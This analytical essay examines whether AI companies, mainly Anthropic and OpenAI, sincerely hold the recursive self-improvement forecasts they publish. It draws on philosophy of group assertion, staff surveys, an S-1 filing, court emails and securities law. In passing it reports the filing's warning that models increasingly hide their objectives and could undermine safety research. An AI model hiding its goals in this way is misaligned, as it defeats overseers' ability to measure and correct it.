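Drift like this reliably exaggerates a forecast only if the people editing it have a common reason to push the same way, such as wanting the report to get noticed. Suppose the draft would leave a reader thinking an event is 30% likely, and each of six colleagues will accept a change that moves the reader by up to five percentage points from the version in front of them. If all six push upward by the full five points, the reader ends up at 60%. If each is as likely to push down as up, the changes mostly cancel, and the text typically drifts by about 12 points (5 ×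 √6) in either direction. A company can limit the damage by having the forecasting team compare the final version with its own draft, since each colleague compared their changes only with the previous version.

The management scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Dan Kärreman and Andreas Rasche argue in *Bullshit and Organization Studies* (2019) that bullshit is a normal part of organizational life, and that researchers should study what it does there before condemning it. They expect it to be common where managers give orders and set strategy. It can let people who disagree sign the same document. An employee who expects AI to design its successors in 2028 and another who expects it in 2045 can both approve "AI may soon transform how we build AI". Both may recognize this as a compromise, but outsiders take it for a forecast, and those who read "soon" as two or three years have been told something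 the second employee thinks is wrong.

### Choosing who speaks

In a 1996 BBC interview, the journalist Andrew Marr asked Noam Chomsky how he could know that Marr was censoring himself. Chomsky replied that he was sure Marr believed everything he was saying, but "if you believed something different, you wouldn't be sitting where you're sitting". Chomsky was criticizing news organizations, arguing that an employer that selects people with suitable opinions doesn't need to tell them what to say.

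An AI company can do the same with forecasts. Suppose its employees' estimates of the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2030 follow a bell curve with an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the company picks ten employees at random and sends the one with the highest estimate to talk to the press, that estimate will be about 53% on average. If it picks from a hundred, the figure rises to about 68%. A larger company can therefore find a more extreme speaker who is still sincere.

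A company can do this without intending to. Journalists go back to people who give them clear dates, and employees who expect nothing dramatic in the near future have less to tell them. A company doing it on purpose could go further and send its most bullish employee to investors and its most cautious one to a regulator, without asking either to say anything they don't believe.

An employee who expects something by 2028 can honestly say "I expect this by 2028", but not "we expect this by 2028" if she knows that most of her colleagues don't. Audiences often miss the difference, particularly when the speaker has an important title.

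Philosophers have tried to work out when a person's words count as an organization's. Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, distinguishes statements that a group's members make together, like a message that stranded tourists spell out in the sand, from statements made by an authorized spokesperson. Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects this division. A company report doesn't fit neatly into either category, because several people write it together and it also carries the company's authority.

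Jennifer Lackey argues that a spokesperson can gain authority without anyone granting it. In her example, protesters gather outside a dean's office, and one of them, Mary, tells the media what the group objects to. On the first day she is only giving her own opinion of what the group thinks. If the protesters keep meeting and nobody objects to her speaking for them, her statements eventually become the group's.

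### Jack Clark's forecast and Anthropic's report

Jack Clark's public statements are a real case of a person's forecast differing from his company's. A month before the June report, Clark (2026) estimated in *Automating AI Research*, an essay in his newsletter Import AI, that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He put the chance for 2027 at 30%.

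Clark relied mainly on public evidence. The best AI systems' score on a test of fixing real software problems, for example, had risen from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. He also described less impressive results. When AI systems fine-tuned small models to do better on benchmarks, the best of them scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by human researchers. He didn't expect full automation sooner because he thought AI research needs some creativity, which AI systems hadn't yet shown in a major way. The standard example of AI creativity was still a famous move that the Go program AlphaGo had made ten years earlier, and he counted the lack of a much more impressive one as a mild point against his forecast.

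He also said he thinks that if automated AI research hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, this will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in the current technology. He could have stopped at "as soon as 2027", which would have been a safer forecast.

The report that Clark then wrote with Marina Favaro has no such forecast. In its timeline of AI development at Anthropic, the stage at which AI builds its own successors is dated "20XX?". Some of the people working on the report must have known about Clark's figure. He had thanked eight people for their comments on his essay, including Favaro and five of the 17 people who gave feedback on the report. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone suggested including the figure.

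Most of the report's language is compatible with nearly any forecast, including Clark's. Something with a 60% chance of happening by 2028 is "plausible" and "not inevitable". But Favaro and Clark also say that "we're likely heading into" the future where people still set research directions, which is harder to reconcile with Clark's forecast. They present this as one of three possible futures, and full recursive self-improvement is another. If only one of the three can come about, and Clark gives full self-improvement at least 60%, he can give at most 40% to the future he calls likely.

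There are two good ways to remove the contradiction. First, the future with human direction could be a stage on the way to full self-improvement, which fits the phrase "heading into". Second, Clark's forecast is about what an AI system will be *able* to do, and a company with a system capable of building its successor could still have people choose what it works on. Both documents can therefore be sincere, although someone who read only the report would probably guess that Clark's estimate was lower than it is.

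The company's text was more cautious than one of its authors, the opposite of what critics of hype would predict. Favaro may have had a lower estimate, and two authors who write "we" can only say what both accept. Anthropic may have had no agreed date, as one would expect of a large company. Or someone may have noticed that an undated warning gets attention without ever being wrong. Leaving out the date weakened the forecast but also made it safer for Anthropic, so we can infer little about motive from the omission.

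Clark's number reached the public anyway, partly through Anthropic. He repeated it to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* from the company's headquarters. He was speaking as head of the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on the effects of AI. The article covered the institute's new research agenda, an official document that warned of a possible "intelligence explosion". Axios called the institute both "a positioning play" and a source of real information.

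By Lackey's standard, Clark's forecast is arguably becoming Anthropic's, because he keeps making it in an official role and the company doesn't object. Marsili's stricter standard, in *Group Assertions and Group Lies* (2023), seems better here. It requires the speaker to have the authority to commit the group to the truth of a statement, and to use that authority. Clark told Axios "My prediction is", which commits only Clark. If 2028 ends without AI that can build its successor, only he will have been wrong. In the meantime, the company benefits from any attention the forecast attracts, and many readers will remember it as Anthropic's.

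### What it takes for a company to believe something

Whether a company is sincere depends on what it believes, and philosophers disagree about what it means for a company to believe something. The simplest answer is the summative view, defended by Anthony Quinton, that a group believes what all or nearly all of its members believe. On this view, the company whose employees voted on the premises doesn't believe its own prediction, because none of its employees does.

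The summative view has trouble with beliefs that have nothing to do with the group. Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, imagines a stationery manufacturer where everyone happens to admire the same screenwriter. It would be odd to say that the manufacturer has an opinion about screenwriting. Hormio therefore counts only what people believe in their roles as members, on matters that are the group's business. This restriction makes sense for AI companies too. Evidence of what a company believes about recursive self-improvement comes from the views of its research staff, not its catering staff.

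Other philosophers hold that a group can believe something that no member believes. Margaret Gilbert thinks a group believes whatever its members have openly and jointly accepted as the group's position. *Group belief*, a short Oxford University Press article in which Lackey criticizes this view, illustrates it with a philosophy department choosing a graduate student. The members agree that Jane Smith is the most qualified candidate, although none of them believes it. Privately, they all think only that she is the candidate the administration is most likely to approve. The department then argues for her and recruits her on the basis that she is the most qualified. The easiest explanation of its behavior is that the department believes this.

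On Gilbert's view, the three employees could make their company believe the prediction by agreeing to let the result of the vote stand. The company would then be sincere when it published the prediction.

Lackey objects that this makes it too hard for a group to lie. In her slightly fictionalized example, the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all know that smoking is addictive and causes cancer. Because of the money at stake, they jointly adopt the official position that it is neither very addictive nor harmful, and the company defends this position in public. If joint acceptance were belief, Philip Morris would believe what it was saying and wouldn't be lying. The objection is convincing, and it matters for forecasts because, on the joint acceptance view, a board that wanted to publish an exciting date could make the forecast sincere by passing a resolution.

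A third view fits the vote even more closely. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), a discussion of Lackey's work, describes a theory on which a group believes a conclusion if most of its relevant members believe each premise, and they all know that the conclusion is true exactly when the premises are. The three employees meet these conditions, so on this theory the company believes a prediction that all of them reject. Unlike joint acceptance, this theory doesn't let a board choose the company's beliefs at will, because the members have to believe the premises.

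Lackey's own theory has two requirements. A significant percentage of the people with authority over the matter must believe the claim, and their reasons, taken together, must not seriously contradict one another. The vote fails the first requirement. The second would rule out some forecasts that everyone agrees with. Suppose half of a company's forecasters expect recursive self-improvement by 2030 because chips are plentiful and good ideas hardly matter, while the other half expect it because good ideas are plentiful and chips hardly matter. Lackey would say the company has no belief about 2030. This seems harsh when everyone gives the same date, but the forecast is fragile because the agreement might disappear if either half persuaded the other about chips and ideas.

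Lackey and Hormio also think that a belief has to be fairly stable, so a group that would answer differently every time it discussed the same evidence doesn't have one. The company that could have published 0.8%, 16%, 30% or 73% didn't have much of a belief to report if its figure depended on who did the arithmetic that week.

These theories give different answers about the vote because they suit different purposes. For investors who want to know how the company will act, its formal position is a good guide, whatever its employees privately think. But investors who want to know how likely recursive self-improvement is are relying on the judgment of the people who study it, and a formal position that none of those people shares is of little use. Forecasts are mostly useful for the second purpose, so Lackey's theory seems best for judging them. *Groups can speak* (2025), a thesis from the University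 of St Andrews, argues that anyone who thinks groups make assertions in their own right must also accept that a group's beliefs are more than its members' beliefs. Lackey's theory allows for that, because it makes a group's beliefs depend also on how its members' reasons fit together.

### Who is insincere

Lackey says that a group lies if it states something it believes to be false and intends to be deceptive. Marsili broadens this definition in two ways. A group can lie without hoping to fool anyone, for instance when it denies something everybody knows purely to avoid a conviction. It can also lie without being sure that its statement is false, as long as it is more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. In Marsili's example, based loosely on the run-up to the Iraq war, American officials announce that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction even though they agree that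 it probably doesn't.

Marsili's second change is essential for forecasts, because hardly anyone is sure what will happen by 2030. The three employees who put the chance at 16% are all much more confident that the prediction is false than that it is true. If the company says flatly that AI will design its own successors by 2030, its statement counts as a lie under Marsili's test on any theory that ties the company's confidence to theirs. Marsili doesn't know how to apply the test to groups whose members have different levels of confidence, but these three have the same confidence in the conclusion.

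Still, "lie" is an odd word for the result of a vote in which the employees believed their answers. The insincerity, if there is any, comes when someone publishes the conclusion as the company's expectation while knowing that nobody there expects it. That person could avoid it by writing that most of the staff accept each premise but none accept the conclusion, although readers would then want to know why the company was publishing this.

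Everyone in the drafting example may have been sincere. The designer may have believed that AI will design its own successors one day, and the others believed that their changes were harmless. But if the company never checked whether its forecasters still agreed with the text, it was bullshitting in roughly Frankfurt's sense. Marsili discusses a case that Lackey adapted from the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, in which BP's managers announce that the chemicals they are using to clean it up are safe, without knowing or trying to find out whether this is true. Marsili classifies this as bullshit because the managers aren't more confident that the claim is false than that it is true. A company has even less excuse for not asking its own forecasters what they think, since asking them is easier than testing chemicals.

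Philosophers disagree more about a spokesperson who sincerely believes something the group doesn't. In 2019 the new head of the US Environmental Protection Agency played down climate change as an environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists had reported on the danger for years. Hormio argues that the agency lied, even if its head believed every word, because a group's honest statement has to fit what the group knows and has said before, unless the group gives a coherent reason for the change, such as new evidence. The head had authority to speak for the agency, but his believing something didn't make it the agency's belief.

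This standard is harder to apply to an AI company. The agency's scientists knew a good deal about climate change, but nobody at an AI company knows when AI will design its own successors. The company can still know what its forecasters expect. If their middle date is 2035 in writing, and the chief executive announces 2028 as the company's forecast without mentioning their estimate, the announcement fails Hormio's test. Hormio allows leaders to overrule their specialists for a coherent reason, so the chief executive could pass the test by explaining why she thinks the forecasters are too cautious. That would also tell her listeners that the forecasters disagree, which is probably the most useful information she could give them.

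An employee who believes her forecast is sincere when she says only "I expect this by 2028". But if a communications director chose her because she was the most bullish person in the company, and wanted listeners to think she was typical, the director has used her honest statement to mislead them. If the director chose her for some other reason, listeners may be just as wrong about what the company's staff expect, but no one has deceived them.

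Marsili gives a similar example. A company called Nicotella discovers that the batteries in its new e-cigarettes can explode. Its board hides the problem and tells the marketing department to make claims only about the smoke, not about the safety of the device. The department advertises that the smoke is safe, which is true. Marsili says that Nicotella has misled its customers without lying. The people who wrote the advertisements may not have known about the batteries, in which case they believed both what they wrote and what customers would conclude from it. Only the board, which didn't write the advertisements, would then have been insincere.

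## Comparing public claims with staff surveys, investor filings and private records

Nicotella's advertisements were true, so nobody could have caught its board by reading them alone. An outsider would have needed something to compare them with, such as the board's instructions to the marketing department. An outsider assessing a company's AI forecasts can usefully check five things: what its staff expect, what it tells investors, what its leaders write in private, when it chooses to speak, and how it handles a forecast that slips. All five are more likely to expose an executive who will say anything useful, whether or not she believes it, than one who chooses which of her real beliefs to state publicly.

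### What Anthropic's staff expect

If staff expected far less than their company's public forecasts suggest, the company would almost certainly be exaggerating. Anthropic has published some evidence on this in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compares the answers of 1,334 of its staff with those of 10,980 US adults.

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
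| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | More than half | 5% of workers |
| Share of their working time they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030, on average | 75% | 28% among workers |
| Growth of the US economy in 2030 that their answers imply (median) | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The growth figures were calculated by putting each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model. 박정환 (2026) describes the method in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the full report. Staff from every department answered an internal poll between August 9 and 12. Later that month, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed the adults, who came from an online panel. When it repeated the survey in September, the share of adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%.

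The size of Anthropic's workforce gives a rough response rate. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), the company's revenue per employee was more than $6.6 million in September. Anthropic had roughly 5,300 employees if that figure uses revenue over the past year, or 10,300 if it uses the latest quarter's annual rate, so about 25% or 13% of them answered. Employees who are excited about AI may have been more likely to reply. If everyone who didn't reply thought like the US public, which is an extreme assumption, only about half of all staff would expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but staff would still be more optimistic than the public.

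The 91% is also easy to misread as a probability. Someone who thinks the discovery is 55% likely would presumably give the same answer as someone who is certain of it. If the 91% all thought the discovery barely more likely than not, and the rest thought it impossible, the average probability would be 46%.

The survey makes it hard to believe that Anthropic's staff privately think the company's forecasts are nonsense. It is weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, because an AI system could make a great discovery in chemistry without being able to build its successor. The survey also covers salespeople and lawyers, not just researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, divides the company into true believers, effective altruists and people with hopes for the share sale. An average across all of them isn't the research team's forecast, and Anthropic stressed that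 the answers weren't the company's forecast either.

Staff have an innocent reason to expect more of AI than the public does, since they see it do more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive AI agents were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. Zhou (2026) adds in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that the agents spend 80% of their time waiting for a person to reply. If the six hours include the waiting, agents are active for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour. Even so, someone who works alongside agents all day has better grounds for a forecast than someone who has rarely used a chatbot.

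### Researchers speaking for themselves

Researchers may be more candid with an interviewer than with their employer's pollsters. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports anonymous interviews, held in August and September 2025, about AI that automates AI research. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed to take part. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics.

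Twenty of the researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles, such as AI's lack of the judgment to pick good ideas.

The most useful result for judging sincerity is that everyone at the companies said colleagues regularly discussed recursive improvement. One researcher was impressed that leaders were aware of the worries and would "bring them up on their own". Leaders who had invented the forecast for investors wouldn't need to do that at work. The same researcher trusted the leaders but didn't accept the most dramatic version of the story, expecting real progress to be "much more gradual" than the usual all-or-nothing picture.

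Seven volunteers can't represent the staff of five companies. Field and colleagues recruited ten of their 25 participants through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training program, which probably favoured people who take the subject seriously. Participants could also review their own quotations before publication.

Some sceptical participants said that AI companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. A startup founder said the companies need to raise perhaps another $20 billion every year and must manage investors' expectations to do it. These remarks describe a motive, but nobody in the study described a colleague who privately expected less than the company was saying.

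Some academics may say less in public than they believe. One participant said that in a university "you can't talk about this" without risking funding, and another said that people who raise the subject there may look like crackpots. Academic caution could therefore explain part of the gap between company and academic forecasts, even if company forecasts are also inflated.

Neither study asked whether people agreed with their own company's wording, as a test for amplification would need to do. Researchers could show staff a forecast from their company's report and ask for their own probability, then ask the same of outsiders who had read the report and outsiders who hadn't. Suppose the staff put recursive self-improvement by 2030 at 35%, outsiders who read the report put it at 60%, and outsiders who didn't read it put it at 25%. The report would have moved its readers from 10 points below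 the staff's estimate to 25 points above it. Investigators would still need evidence about how the company wrote the report to tell whether anyone intended this.

Staff can also speak publicly without going through their employer's editors. Several did so in September 2026, including a researcher who resigned from Anthropic. Someone who resigns no longer needs a manager's approval but may still own shares, and people who leave over a disagreement are unlikely to be typical of those who stay.

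When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, expecting to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the shares. He probably meant what he said, since he was willing to give up that much to speak freely, and he was more alarmed about how soon AI would transform the world than OpenAI was in public. His case is evidence against the idea that all insiders secretly know the forecasts are inflated, though it can't show what his colleagues thought.

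### What Anthropic told investors

Outsiders can compare what a company tells the public with what it tells investors. Anthropic made this possible on October 26, 2026, when it published its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It then warns investors that its products might do humanity enormous harm.

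In its S-1 filing, Anthropic says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. It says that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. It adds that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, because they have become better at hiding their objectives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, thought these were perhaps the wildest risk disclosures any company had made before going public, and Axios also found the filing unusually candid.

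In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same document. He complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats aligning AI as an ordinary technical problem. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and that it was playing down the danger "quite a lot".

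Both readings can be right, because they use different standards. Nolan compared Anthropic with other companies that sell shares, hardly any of which mention the end of humanity. Mowshowitz compared the filing with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The statement that AI "could pose" existential risks is compatible with that estimate and with a much lower one, such as 0.1%.

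Mowshowitz's comparison is the relevant one for amplification, but it doesn't show which version, if either, is distorted. Anthropic may exaggerate the danger in its essays to get attention, or understate it in the filing to avoid frightening investors. It may also hold the same view throughout and write each document in the style its readers expect. Lawyers help write an S-1, much of it is standard text, and a company lists risks there partly so that investors can't later complain that it hid them. The filing's candour is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a company has little to lose by including a warning that protects it from lawsuits.

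The more interesting difference is over recursive self-improvement. According to Huxiu, Anthropic lists it among the safety risks of AI. But Mowshowitz says the core business plan in the filing is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The June report, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, described recursive self-improvement mainly as something that might happen and that the world should be able to slow down. Someone who read only that report might not realize that Anthropic thought it needed recursive self-improvement to keep up with its rivals.

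A company can sincerely fear something and also think it has to do it before its competitors. The two documents agree about pausing, since Mowshowitz found that Anthropic still intends to slow down only if the rest of the industry does. But Anthropic first tells the public that AI may soon build itself, while it first tells investors that it must make AI do so. "Closing the loop" could also mean something looser than AI building its successors without people, in which case Mowshowitz's translation exaggerates the contrast.

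### The emails in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Private records are the best place to look for signs that someone doesn't believe what they say in public. Few are available outside company archives, but a legal dispute between Elon Musk and OpenAI made years of emails, diary entries and sworn testimony public. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission.

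In a July 2017 email, OpenAI's leaders told Musk that AI should solve robotics completely within three years. They also thought that in "as little as four years" a single overnight experiment would use enough computing power that, with the right algorithm, it would have a real chance of producing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Nine months later, OpenAI wrote in its public charter only that the timeline to such AI "remains uncertain".

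OpenAI's private forecast was therefore bolder than its public one, the opposite of what we would expect if the company were hyping its public claims. It was also badly wrong about robotics. The email is weaker evidence that the company's leaders really believed in very fast progress than it seems, because Musk was OpenAI's main funder at the time and the email was partly a case for spending much more on computers. Leaders can amplify a belief in a private message to a funder, just as they can in a press release.

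The records contain a better example of a message chosen for its effect, though it concerns openness rather than forecasts. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup." OpenAI could honestly tell researchers that it was sharing its work, but those who took this as a permanent principle would have been mistaken. Founders may reasonably expect their plans to change, but a candid recruiter would have mentioned that the openness might not last.

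The diary of Greg Brockman, another co-founder, is closer to a private record, because he had no reader to persuade. In 2017 he worried that telling people OpenAI was committed to remaining a nonprofit would turn out to have been a lie if it changed its structure three months later. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted the diary out of context. Lawyers on both sides choose which documents to emphasize, so court records are selective, like a company's own publications, but each side has a reason to publish what the other would leave out.

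Sutskever also testified about a memo in which he had accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying in his dealings with colleagues. Like the diary, the memo bears on whether people at OpenAI could trust what they were told, but it doesn't show that anyone there privately doubted the company's forecasts about AI.

None of these records is recent enough to test what OpenAI said about recursive self-improvement in 2026. An investigator would need estimates written in the weeks before an announcement by people with no reason to impress the reader. The closest available evidence is the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which differed more in emphasis than in substance.

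### Three days in June

Anthropic confidentially filed its draft S-1 on June 1, 2026, and published its report on recursive self-improvement on June 4. The three-day gap is weaker evidence of strategic amplification than it seems. The timing would be a clear case if the company had chosen that week to excite investors and readers came away with a stronger forecast than the company held.

If Anthropic publishes an average of one striking document about AI progress a month, on dates unrelated to its finances, the chance that at least one of a year's twelve appears in a given week is 1 − (1 − 7/365)¹² ≈ 21%. That is unusual enough to notice. But critics would also have been suspicious of a report published around a funding round, the public filing, the pricing of the shares or the first day of trading. Across five separate weeks, the chance of at least one coincidence is 1 − (1 − 35/365)¹² ≈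 70%.

A critic who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that Anthropic times its reports for investors can use these numbers to update her estimate. If she had named the week of the confidential filing in advance, and thought a company timing its reports would have a 60% chance of publishing that week, her estimate should rise to about 55%. If she would have counted a report in any of the five weeks as evidence, and thought such a company would have a 95% chance of publishing in at least one of them, her estimate should rise only to 37%.

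Anthropic also published its staff survey ten days before the public filing, and METR published its assessment of the company's acceleration ten days after it. These dates could be part of a pattern, or they could be a coincidence, since Anthropic publishes constantly and spent half a year preparing to sell shares. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*, a newsletter post about the filing, that all three of the big AI companies expected to sell shares had filed by June. OpenAI published its document about recursive self-improvement on June 2, so its timing could be treated as suspicious too.

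June was also an odd time to try to raise the share price, because ordinary investors couldn't read the S-1 until late October or buy shares until November. A report in June could still have influenced the banks and large funds that were forming a view of the company, and it might have shaped how journalists discussed the company for months. The report drew on experiments and a staff poll from March and April, so it could have been ready by early June for reasons unrelated to the filing.

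A proper test would need many announcements. Researchers would have to list everything a company published about the pace of AI, including routine documents, and decide in advance which financial events count and how close in time a document must be to one. People who don't know the publication dates should rate how dramatic each document is. The researchers could then check whether the most dramatic documents cluster around financial events more than they would if the dates were randomly shuffled.

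Researchers would also have to allow for common causes. A successful new model gives a company something to write about and a good moment to raise money, so announcements and fundraising will tend to occur together even if nobody coordinates them. Helpful comparisons would include a company that isn't raising money and a financial date that the company doesn't choose, such as one delayed by a regulator.

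If the chosen windows cover 20% of the year and deliberate timing raises the share of dramatic announcements inside them to 40%, researchers would need about 36 such announcements to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At one a month, that would take three years. An internal calendar showing that someone had held back a finished report until the filing would establish deliberate timing much sooner.

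### Announcing a longer timeline

A company can also mislead people by updating them only when its forecast moves in a direction that suits the company. Suppose its forecasters' median date for recursive self-improvement moves from 2032 to 2030, then to 2033, 2031 and 2034. If the company makes an announcement only when the date gets closer, the public hears 2030 and then 2031. Both announcements are honest, but people end up expecting recursive self-improvement three years earlier than the forecasters do.

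Anthropic has made a series of forecasts about "powerful AI" that can be checked. Amodei defines the term roughly as AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In October 2024, he wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that it could come "as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, but again that it might take considerably longer.

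The early end of his range had moved from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, but readers would have noticed only if they found the older essay. The government had also received a firmer forecast than either essay gave the public. There are ordinary reasons for the difference. AI had progressed for five months between the first essay and the advice to the White House, and officials asking what to prepare for may want an expectation rather than a range. But the firmer forecast was also more useful for persuading them to act.

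Another of Amodei's forecasts was easier to check. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Fifteen months later, Anthropic reported that AI wrote a little over 80% of the code it merged, and explained its leaders' higher figures in a footnote. The news had presented the forecast as a prediction about all code, but the correction was in small print and covered only Anthropic's code. Still, the direction of the forecast was right, and a delay of a year or so is not a large error.

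Musk, who also ran an AI company, xAI, is a plainer example. In April 2024 he predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest human within about two years, and probably in 2025. In January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of that year, or by the end of 2027 at the latest. People who heard only the newer forecast would have learned that such AI was close without learning that he had already pushed the date back.

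OpenAI did better with its research targets. In October 2025 Altman publicly set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028, and said the company might totally fail to reach them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built the intern. This doesn't show how the company would have announced a failure, but committing to a public date made it harder to fail quietly, because anyone who remembered the date could have asked what happened.

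Longer timelines can get attention too. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research. At the end of that year, they published a new model that predicted the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier one had, and the press covered the change. Kokotajlo's group is a nonprofit with no AI model to sell, so it had less to lose by publishing the longer timeline, although forecasters also risk their reputations when they change their minds.

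Even an honest company may announce more good news than bad, because of how evidence about AI arrives. A rational forecaster can't expect her probability to rise or fall on average, since if she did, she should change it now. In symbols, E[*p*₂] = *p*₁, where *p*₁ is her probability today, *p*₂ is her probability at a later date, and E is the average over everything she might learn in between. Rises can still be more frequent than falls if they are smaller, because only the sizes of the changes weighted by their chances have to balance.

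Suppose a forecaster's probability is 40% and a new model will come out next month. She thinks there is a one in three chance that it will be impressive enough to raise her probability to 60%. For her expected forecast to stay at 40%, she must drop to 30% if it isn't: (1/3 × 60) + (2/3 × 30) = 40. Her forecast will fall twice as often as it rises, but by half as much. An impressive model makes the news, while a disappointing month gives nobody an obvious reason to make an announcement. AI progress also accelerated in 2026, so honest forecasters had good reason to move their dates earlier.

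In financial reporting, a fixed schedule can help resolve suspicions about missing information. When Anthropic published its S-1 without full third-quarter results, some people accused it of hiding them because growth had slowed. Mowshowitz thought 26 days had been too short to prepare accounts to the required standard, and expected the results in the next version. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes CNBC's report that Anthropic filed them on November 2, within a week of his prediction. AI companies have no comparable schedule for their forecasts, so suspicions about a missing update can last indefinitely.

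Clark gave AI that can build its own successor a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. If it hasn't arrived when 2027 ends, and he has learned nothing else, his 60% should fall to (60 − 30)/(100 − 30) ≈ 43%. He might have other evidence by then that justifies a higher number. But anyone can check in January 2028 whether he publishes a new forecast, and whether he and Anthropic give it as much attention as they gave the old one.

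## How securities law treats an honest opinion that misleads

Investors who bought shares because of a company's forecast can sue if it misled them. An American court will then ask whether the company believed the forecast and, separately, whether it gave investors a false idea of the basis for it, so a company can lose even if it proves that it was honest.

### Opinions the speaker doesn't hold

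In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), the US Supreme Court considered directors who had apparently expressed an opinion they didn't hold. A parent company that owned 85% of a Virginia bank wanted to buy out the other shareholders at $42 a share. The bank's directors recommended the deal and called the price "high" and "fair". Doris Sandberg, a shareholder, argued that they didn't believe the price was either, and had recommended the deal because they feared losing their seats. A jury agreed and awarded her another $18 a share.

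The directors argued that "high" was only an opinion. The Court replied that people who state an opinion also state as fact that they hold it, so an insincere opinion can be a false statement. But the justices also required the opinion to be wrong or misleading about its subject, here the price, because they didn't want trials solely about a director's "unclean heart". Sandberg ultimately lost because the parent company had enough votes to complete the deal without the small shareholders.

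The legal rule is therefore narrower than the ordinary idea of a lie. An executive who tells investors that recursive self-improvement is near, while believing it is decades away, has lied, but she probably isn't liable if she happens to be right. A hidden motive isn't enough for liability either, so investors can't win just by proving that a company published a sound forecast to lift its share price.

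### Honest opinions with nothing behind them

The leading case on sincere opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in documents for a 2005 share sale that it believed its contracts complied with the law. According to the Los Angeles Times (2015), the federal government later alleged that the company had received kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers registration statements. Investors suing under Section 11 don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, only that the document contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading.

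According to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements* (2015), the funds accepted that Omnicare's opinion was honest. The appeals court had thought honesty didn't matter if the opinion was wrong. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Supreme Court, disagreed. Someone who says "we believe" claims only to hold a belief, so if they do hold it, the statement is true even if the belief is mistaken.

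An opinion can also contain an ordinary factual claim. The law firm Seyfarth describes Kagan's example of a chief executive who cites her company's patented technology as the reason for her opinion. If there is no such technology, she can be liable even if she sincerely holds the opinion.

Kagan then considered omissions. A reasonable investor may take an opinion to imply something about how the speaker formed it, and a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker formed it differently. Kagan's main example was a company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. Investors know that legal opinions can be wrong, but they expect them to rest on more than intuition. They would also have grounds to complain if the company's lawyers had advised the opposite, or if the company knew that the federal government disagreed. In Kagan's words, an investor expects an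 opinion that "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession at the time".

This doesn't oblige a company to disclose every fact against its opinion. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior colleague has doubts, the company can say it believes the practice is lawful without mentioning those doubts, even if the junior lawyer turns out to be right. A company can also protect itself by explaining what its opinion is based on or how tentative it is. Investors who sue must identify particular facts that the company omitted, which Kagan called "no small task".

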